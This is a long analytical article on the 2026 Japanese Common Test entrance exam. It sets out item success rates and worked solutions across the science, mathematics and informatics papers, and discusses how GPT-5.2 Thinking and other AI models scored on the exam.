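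1. Four carbons in a straight chain can have the double bond at the end (1-butene) or in the middle (2-butene).
2. A branched chain of three carbons with one attached to the middle allows only one position for the double bond (2-methylpropene). That makes three structural isomers.
3. A double bond can't rotate freely, so a molecule has two forms if both of its double-bonded carbons carry two different groups. Only 2-butene meets this condition. Its two end carbons can lie on the same side of the double bond or on opposite sides.

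The answers are 3 and 1, matching the answer key. About half of the candidates got each one right (50.48% and 47.88%). The most common mistake was to include the spatial isomers, which the question did not ask for. Counting them correctly gives 4 and 2.

The other four items with success rates below 40% depended more on knowledge. They concerned the acidity of salt solutions (32.94%), the procedure for separating metal ions (33.35%), solutions that resist changes in acidity (37.33%), and silicon (37.79%). 西 notes that candidates could have answered the salt item from the introductory course. The silicon item was difficult because it required facts about amorphous silicon and optical fibres, which pupils tend to skip.

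Partial knowledge could also mislead people. One item was to identify the compound in which hydrogen does not have its usual oxidation number of +1. The answer was sodium hydride (NaH), where it is −1. In the survey, 34% chose hydrogen peroxide (H₂O₂), which is also a famous exception, but for the oxidation number of oxygen.

Candidates coped fairly well with unfamiliar material. The last large question included the formation of polyimides, a family of heat-resistant plastics, by a reaction new to the candidates. The paper showed the reaction, and 73.11% could predict its product, while 57.00% could work back from a polyimide's structure to its starting materials. An experiment with an "alcohol rocket" looked daunting but required only the gas laws and the proportions in which substances react, and about 56% got each of its two answers right.

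The questions used several kinds of figures. Candidates had to identify a cross-section through a hexagonal close-packed crystal, in which atoms are arranged like stacked oranges, and 52.68% did so. This was difficult because they had to picture a solid from an unusual angle. They also had to say which form of the amino acid glycine was most common at three points on a titration curve, a graph of acidity as a chemist adds alkali. Between 67% and 71% got each point right.

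### Basic Physics

The Basic Physics average rose from 24.78 in 2025 to 34.68. The paper opened with four short items on an iceberg, electrical resistance, units of radiation, and a stadium crowd's "wave", followed by a question about a moving cart and then one on heat and electricity. 吉田, who analysed both physics papers, found no eccentric or very difficult items, but few that candidates could solve just by putting numbers into a formula.

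In the hardest item, at 43.75%, candidates had to say how a wire's resistance depends on its length and cross-sectional area, and choose the unit of resistivity, the property of a material that makes it resist current. In the survey, 38% chose the option in which only the unit was wrong, and so lost all 4 points.

Pupils didn't need to have memorised the unit of resistivity, because they could derive it from the formula for resistance, R = ρL ÷ S, where ρ is resistivity, L is length and S is area. This gives ρ = RS ÷ L. Resistance is in ohms, area in square metres and length in metres, so resistivity is in ohms × m² ÷ m, or ohm-metres. 吉田 takes the result as a sign that pupils normally pay little attention to units.

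In the cart question, a smartphone app recorded the strength of the magnetic field as the cart passed magnets, and candidates had to work out the cart's motion from the peaks in the graphs. As an invented example, suppose the magnets are 0.20 m apart and the graph peaks at 1.0, 1.5 and 1.9 seconds.

1. Each peak marks the moment when the cart passes a magnet.
2. The cart covers the first 0.20 m in 0.5 seconds, an average speed of 0.40 m/s. It covers the next 0.20 m in 0.4 seconds, or 0.50 m/s.
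3. If the acceleration is constant, the average speed over each stretch is the cart's actual speed halfway through the time it took. The cart was therefore moving at 0.40 m/s at 1.25 seconds and at 0.50 m/s at 1.70 seconds.
4. The slope of a graph of speed against time is the acceleration: (0.50 − 0.40) ÷ (1.70 − 1.25) ≈ 0.22 m/s².

Four items tested this kind of reasoning. Reading the peaks was the easiest item in the paper, with a success rate of 90.74%, and 80.25% of test-takers found the acceleration from the slope of a speed graph. The lowest rate of the four, 70.10%, was for choosing the graph of a cart moving at constant speed, on which evenly spaced magnets would produce evenly spaced peaks. About 18% chose a graph for a cart that slows down. 吉田 wonders whether they forgot that the rail was smooth, which would mean they misunderstood the physical situation rather than the graphs.

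The iceberg item had a similar trap. The upward force on floating ice equals the weight of the seawater it displaces, so the calculation needs the density of seawater and the volume of the submerged part. About 19% used the density of the ice instead.

### Basic Chemistry

Basic Chemistry had 16 items in two large questions. The first, worth 30 points, covered topics from across the introductory course, from the arrangement of electrons in atoms to distillation. The second, worth 20, was about fertilisers. Candidates did much worse on the second question, with an average item success rate of 46.82%, compared with 64.80% on the first.

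The hardest item concerned a fertiliser that mixes two ammonium phosphates. Candidates had to say how the percentages of nitrogen and phosphorus change as one compound replaces the other. Only 16.69% got it right, compared with the 12.5% at most expected from random guessing, since the correct answer was option 8 and there were therefore at least eight options.

Another いちごドリルプリント sheet (2026) presents the same chemistry as a four-option question. Diammonium hydrogen phosphate, (NH₄)₂HPO₄, gives off ammonia (NH₃) when heated and becomes ammonium dihydrogen phosphate, NH₄H₂PO₄. The change is easiest to follow with 1 mol of the starting compound and rounded atomic masses (H = 1, N = 14, O = 16, P = 31).

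1. One mole of (NH₄)₂HPO₄ has a mass of 132 g, including 28 g of nitrogen and 31 g of phosphorus.
2. It loses one mole of ammonia, which has a mass of 17 g and contains 14 g of nitrogen.
3. That leaves 115 g of NH₄H₂PO₄, with 14 g of nitrogen and the original 31 g of phosphorus.
4. To get the percentages, each mass has to be divided by the new total.

| Composition | Total mass | Nitrogen | Phosphorus | Nitrogen share | Phosphorus share |
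|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (NH₄)₂HPO₄ | 132 g | 28 g | 31 g | 21.2% | 23.5% |
| Half of each, by moles | 123.5 g | 21 g | 31 g | 17.0% | 25.1% |
| All NH₄H₂PO₄ | 115 g | 14 g | 31 g | 12.2% | 27.0% |

The nitrogen percentage falls and the phosphorus percentage rises. According to 西, the most noticeable wrong answer was option 7. The people who chose it had worked out that the mass of nitrogen falls and the mass of phosphorus stays the same, but in the last step they overlooked the fall in total mass. The question needs almost no memorised chemistry if the formulas are given.

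Candidates made a similar mistake on another fertiliser item, which asked how much calcium cyanamide (CaCN₂) a sample of lime nitrogen contained. The correct answer rate was 34.68%, and many of the other candidates stopped after calculating the percentage of nitrogen. Nitrogen makes up 28 of the 80 mass units in CaCN₂, or 35%, so a sample that is 21% nitrogen is 60% calcium cyanamide (21 ÷ 0.35).

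The lowest rate in the first large question was 31.70%, for an item on the proportions in which substances react. Wrong answers were spread over several options. 西 suspects that many candidates failed to see which substance would run out first or overlooked the coefficients in the equation.

### Basic Biology

Basic Biology was the easiest of the four for human candidates, with an average of 36.46, about 5 points higher than in 2025. Its three large questions covered cells and DNA, regulation of the human body, and ecosystems, and included many experiments and graphs. In one, candidates had to work out which orchids were photosynthesising from the carbon dioxide that green and white plants of the same kind took in or gave off in light and darkness. Another dealt with how fish and bullfrogs from abroad affected a native frog.

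In the item with the lowest success rate, which involved no experiment, candidates had to choose the correct statement about features that all cells share, and 37.10% did. 榊原, who analysed the biology papers, says the correct statement was more detailed than pupils were used to, but that the other four were clearly wrong. Candidates could have found the answer by elimination, but presumably many rejected the correct statement because they didn't recognise it.

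The second-to-last item, at 42.24%, was about how DNA copies itself. The two strands of a DNA molecule separate, and each serves as a template for a new partner, so every copy has one old strand and one new one. There are four molecules after two rounds of copying and eight after three, but in both cases only two contain an original strand. The topic was new to the introductory course under the current curriculum. The question also took an unusual form, and 榊原 thinks people who had only practised the standard exercise couldn't answer it.

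By contrast, 89.90% correctly interpreted a graph of cumulative COVID-19 cases by number of vaccine doses. 榊原 says the set-up looked complicated at first, but the statements were easy to check against the graph.

### Basic Earth Science

Basic Earth Science had the lowest human average of the four basic papers, 28.17, down from 34.49 in 2025. According to 安原, the Azabu teacher, this was the third-lowest average since the subject began in 2015. The questions covered the Earth's interior and history, the atmosphere and oceans, space, and natural disasters. Some required details that textbooks mention only in captions, and others used unfamiliar figures.

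The hardest item, at 23.51%, combined a world map with a graph. The map showed the slow circulation of deep water through the oceans, with points X, Y and Z along its route. The graph had three curves, A, B and C, showing how much oxygen the water contained at each depth. Candidates had to match the curves to the points. The solution takes three steps:

1. The text explains that deep water loses oxygen as time passes.
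2. The map shows that the water passes X first, then Y, then Z.
3. The curve with the most oxygen at depth therefore belongs to X and the one with the least to Z, which makes the order C, B, A.

Three curves can be matched to three points in six ways, and the correct answer was option 6, so the options were probably the six possible matchings. A guess would then succeed about 17% of the time. The item needed no prior knowledge of ocean oxygen. 安原 warns that people easily miss information in the text when a figure is unfamiliar, which fits the low success rate.

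A pair of seismograms also required careful reading, but 60.09% answered that item correctly. An earthquake sends out fast P waves and slower S waves, and the gap between their arrivals grows in proportion to the distance from the earthquake. The gap at station A was twice as long as at station B, so A was twice as far away and the P wave took twice as long to get there. The P wave reached A 4 seconds after it reached B, so it took 8 seconds to reach A and 4 to reach B, which means the earthquake happened 4 seconds before the P wave reached B. Triangles on the figure marked the arrival times, so candidates didn't have to decide where each wave began.

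A question on marble was almost as hard as the ocean question, with 24.78% of candidates getting it right. They had to name the mineral in marble, which is calcite, and the kind of process that formed the rock. The question included a microscope photograph, but candidates hardly needed it. 安原 points out that the other options were quartz and plagioclase, both typical of granite, and that the question described the rock as different from granite.

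Other items with low correct-answer rates also tested facts. Just 36.32% of candidates chose a layer rich in iridium as evidence of the meteorite impact at the end of the Cretaceous period. Only 38.49% correctly answered an item about the early universe, which also required a sense of scale. Candidates had to say how long ago space became transparent to light, which happened about 380,000 years after the universe began. The choices were 10 billion and 13.8 billion years. The answer is 13.8 billion, the age of the universe to the nearest 0.1 billion years, because 380,000 years is only about 0.003% of that age.

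On the one straightforward calculation, which gave the formula for a tsunami's speed and the values to put into it, 77.33% of candidates found the arrival time.

### Recall, calculation and figures

The hardest items in the five papers had different causes.

| Paper | Hardest item | Success rate | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | Equilibrium constant of an ester reaction | 30.12% | Choosing the right formula for a calculation |
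| Basic Physics | Resistance and the unit of resistivity | 43.75% | Recalling or deriving a unit |
| Basic Chemistry | Nitrogen and phosphorus in fertiliser | 16.69% | Completing a chain of reasoning about quantities |
| Basic Biology | Features common to all cells | 37.10% | Recalling detailed facts |
| Basic Earth Science | Oxygen in deep ocean water | 23.51% | Combining a graph with a map and text |

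Calculation was the main obstacle in Basic Chemistry. Candidates' success rates averaged 42% on the six items about amounts or proportions and 67% on the other ten. The gap was much smaller in the full Chemistry paper, where the seven answers that required calculation averaged 53% and the rest 59%. Candidates for the full paper are mostly applicants to science courses, who have practised far more calculations.

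In Basic Biology, people did worse on items that tested only knowledge than on those based on data. By 榊原's classification, they averaged 72% on the nine knowledge items and 79% on the six based on experiments or other data. (The item on copying DNA mixed knowledge with reasoning and belongs to neither group.) Many of the experimental items had long descriptions but only a few statements to check against the results.

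Figures alone seldom made an item hard. The cart question relied on graphs more than any other question in Basic Physics, and its four items averaged 79%, compared with 66% and 64% for the paper's other two large questions. People had trouble when they had to combine a figure with information from elsewhere, as in the ocean item, or rotate a solid object in their heads.

The order of difficulty could easily be different for a language model. GPT-5.2 Thinking did well on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond in OpenAI's tests, so facts such as the unit of resistivity or the iridium layer should be easy for it. It can also write out every quantity in the fertiliser problem, including the total mass that many people forgot. Reading the peaks on a graph, which nine in ten candidates managed, may have been riskier because the model had to locate them in an image. Its full marks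 show that it chose the right options in all the graph items, though this is sometimes possible by elimination.

### The full Physics and Biology papers

The testers found that AI models as a group were especially strong in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, which Bursa describes as subjects with logical reasoning, calculation and a clear structure for solving problems. GPT-5.2 Thinking's full marks in Chemistry and the basic papers fit this finding, but the full Physics and Biology papers were considerably harder than their basic counterparts.

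In Basic Physics, candidates mostly apply one or two familiar relations to an everyday scene. The full Physics paper covers further topics, including alternating current, wave interference, and the motion of charged particles in electric and magnetic fields, and candidates often have to combine several principles. 吉田 thought the 2026 paper resembled the second-stage exams of national and public universities. It had more graphs to read than the 2025 paper and more situations whose outcome was hard to predict. Several early items looked simple but took a long time, which may be why the items in the last large question had an average success rate of only 29.99%.

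In the hardest Physics item, two gases had the same volume and pressure but different temperatures, and candidates had to say which other quantities were equal. The answer, internal energy alone, needed no long calculation, and 12.50% of candidates got it right. About 40% thought that the average kinetic energy of a molecule was equal too.

For a simple ideal gas, internal energy is 1.5 times pressure multiplied by volume, so it must be the same in both gases. The average kinetic energy of a molecule depends only on temperature, so it must differ. If one gas is at 300 kelvin and the other at 600, the hotter one has half as many molecules, each with twice the energy on average, so the total energies are equal. Candidates had to distinguish the energy of the whole gas from the energy of one molecule.

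Figures were again not the main problem for candidates. In a question about a heat engine, 74.97% correctly estimated the net work from a graph. A more abstract question asked for the condition, in coordinates, for interference between a plane wave and a circular one. Only 35.11% answered it correctly, and nearly half chose the same wrong expression.

Full Biology had a human average of 55.01. The main step up from Basic Biology was in the experiments, where candidates had to infer a mechanism, not just check a statement against a graph. In one question, moths react to a bat's ultrasound differently depending on its distance. Most candidates (79.13%) saw from the data that the moths use the loudness of the sound. They then had to work out which of two hearing cells, one more sensitive than the other, would respond at each distance. A loud sound nearby triggers both cells, a fainter one triggers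 only the more sensitive cell, and a very distant one triggers neither. Only 40.92% got this second item right.

The lowest success rates in Biology were in a question on how fruit flies develop, where the five items averaged 38%. The hardest item, with a success rate of 15.20%, required candidates to predict the features of larvae from their parents' genes. Some features depend only on the mother's genes, because she supplies the egg with the molecules that lay out the front and back of the body. If both of her copies of such a gene are defective, all her larvae develop abnormally, even those that inherit a working copy from their father. A candidate who applied the usual rules of inheritance would get the item wrong. 榊原 notes that the 2023 exam had a question with the same content.

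Bursa gives no separate mark for either paper, but the published totals narrow the possible range of GPT-5.2 Thinking's score in Physics. Subtracting the nine full scores, 97 for Japanese history, 91 for geography and 90 for Japanese from the total of about 1,453.5 leaves 275.5 points for the remaining three papers, very likely including Physics, an average of about 92. Japanese was the model's worst subject, so none of the three can have been below 90, which means none can have been much above 95.5.

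If Physics was one of the three, GPT-5.2 Thinking missed between one and three of the 22 items and scored between 90 and about 96, about twice the human average of 45.55. Its specialist physics score was therefore probably closer to its 91 in geography than to its 100 in Chemistry, even though the testers counted physics among the models' strengths and geography among their weaknesses. The same range of scores applies to Biology if it was among the 15 papers, which is less certain.

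## The two mathematics papers, and a second run that lost marks

Candidates sat the two 70-minute mathematics papers on the Sunday afternoon. Mathematics I and A had the lowest human average of the nine papers on which the model scored full marks. That average was 47.20, down from 53.51 in 2025. The average for Mathematics II, B and C rose by about three points to 54.52.

Mathematics I and A has four compulsory questions, and the first two have two parts each. In Mathematics II, B and C, the first three questions are compulsory, and candidates choose three of the other four. The topics and points below come from 木村's analysis of the papers, and the success rates come from 石井's tables.

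| Question | Topic | Points | Success on first item | Success on last item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I and A: 1, part 1 | Sets | 10 | 94.46% | 43.08% |
| I and A: 1, part 2 | Trigonometry | 20 | 91.27% | 2.68% |
| I and A: 2, part 1 | Quadratic functions | 15 | 94.52% | 13.87% |
| I and A: 2, part 2 | Data analysis | 15 | 87.86% | 23.27% |
| I and A: 3 | Plane and solid geometry | 20 | 76.23% | 6.25% |
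| I and A: 4 | Counting and probability | 20 | 85.17% | 3.07% |
| II, B and C: 1 | Circles and regions | 15 | 89.97% | 17.41% |
| II, B and C: 2 | Trigonometric functions | 15 | 95.28% | 17.55% |
| II, B and C: 3 | Calculus | 22 | 95.44% | 28.17% |
| II, B and C: 4 (optional) | Sequences | 16 | 90.88% | 9.13% |
| II, B and C: 5 (optional) | Statistical inference | 16 | 81.36% | 34.01% |
| II, B and C: 6 (optional) | Vectors | 16 | 71.41% | 33.85% |
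| II, B and C: 7 (optional) | Complex numbers and curves | 16 | 88.58% | 34.73% |

Most candidates could start every question, but very few could finish one in Mathematics I and A. Five of the seven items with the lowest success rates in the exam's 19 main subjects are in that paper, and each is the last or second-to-last item of a question. A sixth is the last item on sequences in Mathematics II, B and C.

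The Mathematics II, B and C booklet contains 116 points of questions, but full marks are 100 because candidates answer only three of the four optional questions. The press accounts of LifePrompt's test don't list which optional questions GPT-5.2 Thinking answered. If it answered all four, the testers had to decide which three to count.

### How the blanks build on one another

Candidates work through each solution by filling in blanks in order. An early blank might require a length, the next an angle that depends on it, and a later one the same procedure on a new case. An early mistake can therefore make all the later answers wrong. In the statistics question, one item earned points only if the previous answer was also right.

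The answer boxes also help a little. If they have room for a two-digit number over a one-digit number, a candidate who gets 17/12 has made a mistake. A model that writes out its working can use the same check.

No earlier Common Test had a part only about sets, and 木村 thinks the topic surprised many candidates. A user of the programming site Qiita turned that part into a short program in *大人用 集合と命題「2026年 共通テ◯ト数学ⅠA第1問[1]のみ」を (その1/2)AI先生へ* (2026), and the program's answers match the official key. The question uses the whole numbers from 2 to 20. Set A contains those that share a factor greater than 1 with a number a, and set B contains those that share one with a number b.

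Candidates first had to identify the sets A and B for a = 3 and b = 4. A is the multiples of 3, which 94.46% got right. B is all the even numbers, because every even number shares the factor 2 with 4. The options also included the multiples of 4, and only 75.42% got B right.

The last item reversed the task. Candidates had to find single-digit values of a and b for which 5 is the only number in A that is not in B.

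1. Since 5 is in A, a must be a multiple of 5, and the only single-digit one is 5.
2. That makes A the set 5, 10, 15 and 20. B must contain 10, 15 and 20 but not 5.
3. Since 5 is not in B, b is not a multiple of 5. It must therefore share the factor 2 with 10 and the factor 3 with 15.
4. The only single-digit number divisible by both 2 and 3 is 6, so a = 5 and b = 6.

This problem needs no figure and almost no calculation, yet only 43.08% got it right. 木村 points out that listing every candidate set makes the problem easier but takes time.

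The trigonometry question in Mathematics II, B and C gave candidates more help. They first proved the formula sin(α + β) + sin(α − β) = 2 sin α cos β, or one close to it, and then used it to find the largest value of a function. For example, sin(x + 60°) + sin x becomes 2 sin(x + 30°) cos 30°, or √3 sin(x + 30°), whose largest value is √3. Candidates who had forgotten the formula could still continue because the paper supplied it, but only 17.55% answered the last item correctly.

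### The triangle that 2.68% solved

The hardest item in any of the 19 subjects came at the end of the first question in Mathematics I and A. About 9,200 people got it right. It concerned a triangle PQR whose three sides each touch a circle at one point.

The question opened with quadrilaterals whose opposite angles add up to 180°. A diagonal cuts such a shape into two triangles, and the two angles opposite the diagonal have the same sine. If the sides around one of these angles are a and b, and those around the other are c and d, the quadrilateral's area is ½(ab + cd) times that sine.

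Candidates then applied this to the triangle. 木村 describes the steps but not the measurements. A circle of radius 6, with tangents of length 12 from P and 9 from Q, gives the official answers to the guided part.

1. Join the centre of the circle to the two points where the tangents from P touch it. This makes a quadrilateral of two right-angled triangles with short sides of 12 and 6, so its area is 72.
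2. A radius meets a tangent at 90°, so two opposite angles of the quadrilateral add up to 180° and the area formula applies. It gives 72 = ½(12² + 6²) sin P = 90 sin P, so sin P = 4/5.
3. The same steps at Q give 54 = ½(9² + 6²) sin Q, so sin Q = 12/13.
4. By the sine rule, each side of a triangle is proportional to the sine of the angle opposite. PR is opposite Q and QR is opposite P, so PR : QR = 12/13 : 4/5 = 15 : 13.
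5. Let x be the length of the tangents from R. Then PR = 12 + x and QR = 9 + x. Solving 13(12 + x) = 15(9 + x) gives x = 21/2.

The success rate fell from 43.78% at step 3 to 28.43% at step 4, then to 25.68% at step 5. The drop at step 4 supports 木村's suspicion that many people didn't think of the sine rule.

The last item, worth 4 points, asked candidates to apply the same approach to another case on their own and give a single answer. Neither 木村's analysis nor the answer key gives the measurements for this case. According to 木村, the numbers were fairly clean, but the item took a lot of work. The official answer key lists 2, 1 and 2, so the answer was again 21/2, and a candidate who copied the previous answer would have earned full points for the item.

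The guided case has a shorter solution. A triangle's area equals the radius of its inscribed circle times half the perimeter, and Heron's formula gives the same area from the three sides. If the tangent lengths are p, q and x and the radius is r, combining the two formulas gives r²(p + q + x) = pqx. With the numbers above, 36(21 + x) = 108x, so x = 21/2. The same method would work in the last item if that circle also lay inside the triangle. Heron's formula very likely appeared many times in GPT-5.2 Thinking's training data, but LifePrompt's published results don't show which method the model used.

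A figure makes this question easier to follow, but the text is enough if it specifies which lines touch the circle and gives the lengths. Someone who misreads the point of contact would get every later step wrong.

### A sum built from differences

The last item of question 4 in Mathematics II, B and C had a success rate of 9.13%. Candidates earned its 4 points by marking 7 and 6, probably the numbers of two options in a list. The question was about summing a sequence by first finding a second sequence whose successive differences are the terms of the first. 木村 explains the method but doesn't reproduce the formulas, so the example here is invented.

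Suppose the task is to add up the terms of the sequence n × 2ⁿ, which begins 2, 8, 24. The guided part of such a question might lead candidates to the sequence bₙ = (n − 2)2ⁿ, which begins −2, 0, 8, 32. Its differences are 2, 8 and 24, the terms to be added. When these differences are added, the intermediate values of b cancel, so the sum of the first three terms is the fourth value minus the first, 32 − (−2) = 34.

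A final item without guidance could then ask for the sum of n² × 2ⁿ.

1. A sensible guess for the new sequence is bₙ = (un² + vn + w)2ⁿ, with three unknown numbers.
2. Its difference, bₙ₊₁ − bₙ, works out as (un² + (4u + v)n + 2u + 2v + w)2ⁿ.
3. This must equal n² × 2ⁿ, so u = 1, 4u + v = 0 and 2u + 2v + w = 0. That gives v = −4 and w = 6.
4. The sum of the first n terms is bₙ₊₁ − b₁, or (n² − 2n + 3)2ⁿ⁺¹ − 6.

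For n = 3 the formula gives 6 × 16 − 6 = 90, and adding the terms directly gives 2 + 16 + 72 = 90.

Candidates who had only copied the pattern of the guided part would get stuck at step 1. 木村 says the real item likewise assumed that candidates understood how the earlier calculation worked. The success rate on the item before it was 23.47%, so the rate fell steeply at the end here too.

None of this requires a figure. Before answering, a model can also test its formula on small values of n, as above, and so can a candidate who has enough time.

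### How much of this is time?

Mathematics I and A has 39 separately scored items, which leaves a candidate about 108 seconds for each. Mathematics II, B and C has 50 or 51, depending on the optional questions chosen, which leaves a little over 80 seconds each. Those times include reading. The probability question, about a league of matches, runs to six pages, and its first blank is on the third.

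Nearly everyone reached the last question, and 85.17% got its first item right, after two pages without a blank. The hardest item of all was in question 1. If people had simply run out of time, they should have done worst at the end of the booklet, so they must have left items unfinished along the way.

Difficulty doesn't fully explain that either. Only about one in ten of those who finished the guided triangle also got the second one, although they had just used the method. This may be because the second triangle was worth only 4 points, while the guided steps were worth 9 in total for similar work. The last probability item offered even less for the effort, with 2 points for six correct digits. A sensible candidate with 70 minutes would skip both and come back if there was time.

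木村 thinks the abstract items in the first two questions took up time candidates needed for the last two. In Kawaijuku's survey, the average on question 3 fell from 10.5 to 6.2 points out of 20, and on question 4 from 11.8 to 7.4. He also suspects that lack of time explains the very low average of 2.7 out of 16 on the optional question about complex numbers. That figure looks doubtful, because 石井's tables, which use the official data, put the average at 56.96% of the available points, or about 9 out of 16, the highest of the four optional questions. Kawaijuku may have used a different method to count who chose the question.

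So time pressure probably accounts for much of the fall to 3% at the very end of a question, but less of the earlier fall from 90% to 30% or 40%. Measuring its effect properly would require results from people who sat the paper without a time limit.

The exam's time limits seem to have mattered little to the model. Dong-Ilbo's *日수능시험 치른 챗GPT와 제미나이…승자는 누구?* (2026) reports that Gemini and Claude needed about 20 minutes for mathematics, including entering the questions. If GPT-5.2 Thinking took two to three times as long in mathematics too, it spent 40 to 60 minutes on a paper, surprisingly close to the human limit of 70. It could still work through every item in full without giving up points elsewhere, so the 2.68% overstates how hard the triangle item was for a model.

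### Where a figure is needed

Much of the two papers can be put into words and symbols. The data question in Mathematics I and A used figures from World Aquatics, the governing body of swimming, but one of its harder items needed only two numbers. Candidates were given the two limits beyond which values count as outliers and had to find the interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of the data. Under the rule taught in school, each limit lies 1.5 interquartile ranges beyond the middle half, so the limits are 1.5 + 1 + 1.5 = 4 interquartile ranges apart. If the limits were 20 and 60, the interquartile range would be 10. Only 22.44% got the real item right, and 木村 liked its fresh way of asking about outliers.

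An item on circles in the other paper, also purely verbal, asked why subtracting the equations of two intersecting circles gives the line through the points where they cross. Just 43.76% chose the right reason. For the circles x² + y² = 25 and (x − 8)² + y² = 41, subtracting the second equation from the first cancels the squared terms and leaves 16x − 64 = −16, or x = 3. Any point on both circles satisfies both equations, so it also satisfies their difference. That difference is the equation of a straight line, and only one straight line passes through two points.

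Question 7 was based on the Joukowsky transform, which takes a complex number z to z + 1/z. If z moves around a circle of radius 2 centred on zero, the result traces an ellipse that reaches 2 + ½ = 2.5 from the centre in one direction and 2 − ½ = 1.5 in the other. Few school pupils will have seen this transform, but it is standard in university courses, and a language model can recognise it without a picture.

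The solid geometry question included a drawing of a triangular pyramid, but 木村 found the drawing of little use. Candidates had to draw their own cross-sections, and those who couldn't were unable to start calculating. A model can avoid drawing by giving each corner coordinates and working with equations, if it has the lengths and information about which edges meet where.

The calculus question was harder to answer without its figures. Candidates had to choose the outline of a cubic curve that met certain conditions, and each condition ruled out more curves. The question required little calculation, and 20 of its 22 points came from lists of options. A model must either see the curves or be given an accurate description of them. The statistics question needed a printed table of the normal distribution, though a model may have memorized the common values. For a mean of 50 and a standard deviation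 of 10, a score of 65 is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the table gives a 6.68% chance of exceeding it.

GPT-5.2 Thinking lost no marks on any of this in LifePrompt's test. Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 also scored full marks in Mathematics I and A, according to Dong-A Ilbo. One lucky run is unlikely to explain full marks on that paper by models from three companies. The scores also mean that LifePrompt's way of entering the questions preserved enough of the figures for the models to answer correctly.

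### The run in Toyo Keizai

On 20 January, the day of LifePrompt's announcement, Toyo Keizai published an article on a trial in which GPT-5.2 missed full marks in the Common Test's mathematics. According to its title, a University of Tokyo graduate student explains why generative AI fell short in a subject it is good at.

The article's public opening calls the model "ChatGPT-5.2", which could mean Instant, Thinking or Pro. The writer may have used Thinking, since the opening cites GPT-5.2 Thinking's perfect AIME score just before this, but the version isn't stated. The opening also doesn't give the model's exam score, the failed item, or the form in which the model received the questions.

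A different version or setting would easily explain why the two results differ. A model that does little working is most likely to make a mistake on an item like the second triangle, which has one answer at the end of a long chain of steps. That could happen with Instant, or with Thinking at a low effort setting.

A newspaper trial in South Korea in November 2026 gives some idea of how large such differences can be. Jung (2026), in *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math*, put questions from the country's university entrance exam to several chatbots. The free version of ChatGPT got all 28 English reading questions right but only 32 of 46 in mathematics. Claude Opus 5.5, on a paid plan, answered all 74 correctly, and the free version of Perplexity, an AI search service, answered 71. The chatbots' settings and use of tools differed, so the trial can't isolate the effect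 of any one of these differences.

The input could also explain the lost marks. If the Toyo Keizai writer pasted in extracted text, the model might have lacked a curve or a diagram. LifePrompt's team had run the test in earlier years and would have known how to avoid that.

ChatGPT can also make errors when a question has no figures and is given as clean text. In the Qiita post, a user gave it the sets question as text, with the formulas in a web notation called MathJax, and asked for a program to solve it. Three answers needed correcting, including the list of numbers that share a factor with 4. The post doesn't name the version, and asking for a program is a different task from asking for answers, so it reveals little about GPT-5.2 Thinking in particular.

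The difference between the two runs may be due to chance alone. The two papers together have about 90 items, and a model that gets 1% of items wrong would complete both without a mistake only about 40% of the time. Two runs of the same model with the same settings could therefore easily score differently. In Mathematics I and A, all three models in LifePrompt's test got full marks, which suggests an error rate below 1% on that paper, at least with LifePrompt's set-up.

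The version seems the most likely explanation, mainly because the article is so vague about it, with chance a close second. Neither would make LifePrompt's result wrong, but either would mean that someone who typed the same questions into ChatGPT in January could not count on getting the same score.

### Endo's explanations for the gain

In January, LifePrompt's head, Satoshi Endo, gave better processing and reading as the explanation. In the spring, after the same model had taken the University of Tokyo's own exam, he added that repeated training on reasoning had improved its mathematics.

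The two explanations are compatible, and the papers give some support to both. The calculus question depends heavily on reading conditions and curves correctly, and the probability question on following six pages of text. The triangle and sequence questions depend on working through a long chain of steps without mistakes. A model with full marks must have handled both kinds of question, or chosen some of the options correctly by luck.

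Outside evidence better supports the explanation based on reasoning. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.2 Thinking scored higher than GPT-5.1 Thinking on AIME, which relies much less on long passages and dialogues than the Common Test does. In LifePrompt's 2024 test, according to Dong-A Ilbo, ChatGPT scored 66%, Claude 51% and Gemini 43%. Two years later the scores were 97%, 91% and 91%. Such large gains at three companies suggest an industry-wide change, and training models to reason before they answer was one of the largest in those years.

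Models also became better at reading images, and 세계일보 links ChatGPT's rising scores to more training data. The 2024 and 2026 figures cover whole sets of subjects, so they don't show how much of the gain came from mathematics.

LifePrompt could easily test the two explanations directly by giving GPT-5.2 Thinking the same two papers at its lowest and highest reasoning effort, and then as images and as carefully prepared text. If the marks fell mainly at low effort, the result would favour the explanation Endo gave in the spring, while a large gap between images and text would favour the one he gave in January. None of the press accounts of the January test includes such a comparison.

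## The Informatics I paper

Informatics I is a compulsory course for every Japanese high-school pupil. *note 連載「教科『情報』の入学試験問題って？」のまとめ* (2023), an article in the journal of the Information Processing Society of Japan, lists the course's four areas as problem-solving in the information society, communication and information design, computers and programming, and information networks and the use of data. The course replaced a choice between two older courses in 2022, and the 2026 paper was the second Informatics I paper in the Common Test.

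Pupils seem to find the programming side harder than the data side. In a national survey for the 2024 school year, 76.4% passed a question about trends in a chart of collected data, but only 41.2% passed one about designing an algorithm, according to the education ministry (文部科学省, 2026).

The 2026 paper had four large questions, and the second had two unrelated halves. The page counts below come from *共通テスト「情報 I」問題文中の専門用語* (2026), a study of the exam's vocabulary by the computer scientist 久野. The success rates come from 石井's tables.

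| Question | Scenario | Pages | Points | Average item success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short items, including one on interface design | 8 | 20 | 43.05% |
| 2A | A system for issuing residents' certificates | 6 | 15 | 70.87% |
| 2B | Combining two images | 6 | 15 | 53.13% |
| 3 | Waiting times at a school festival | 6 | 25 | 56.31% |
| 4 | Estimating when cherry trees bloom | 8 | 25 | 67.27% |

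### The short items

The interface item concerned a phone app in which new users scroll a wheel to their year of birth. Candidates were given the birth years of recent users and had to choose the starting year that would minimize total scrolling. The answer is the median, the middle value when all the years are in order. Suppose five users were born in 1990, 2000, 2003, 2004 and 2008. They scroll 13 + 3 + 0 + 1 + 5 = 22 years in total from the median, 2003, and 24 from the mean, 2001. Moving the start away from the median always takes it further from at least as many users as it brings closer. About half of the candidates (50.52%) chose the median.

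The wheel for the month of birth was different because it ran in a circle, from December back to January. If birthdays are spread evenly, the average distance is three months from any starting month, so it doesn't matter which one is chosen. That item had a success rate of 74.10%.

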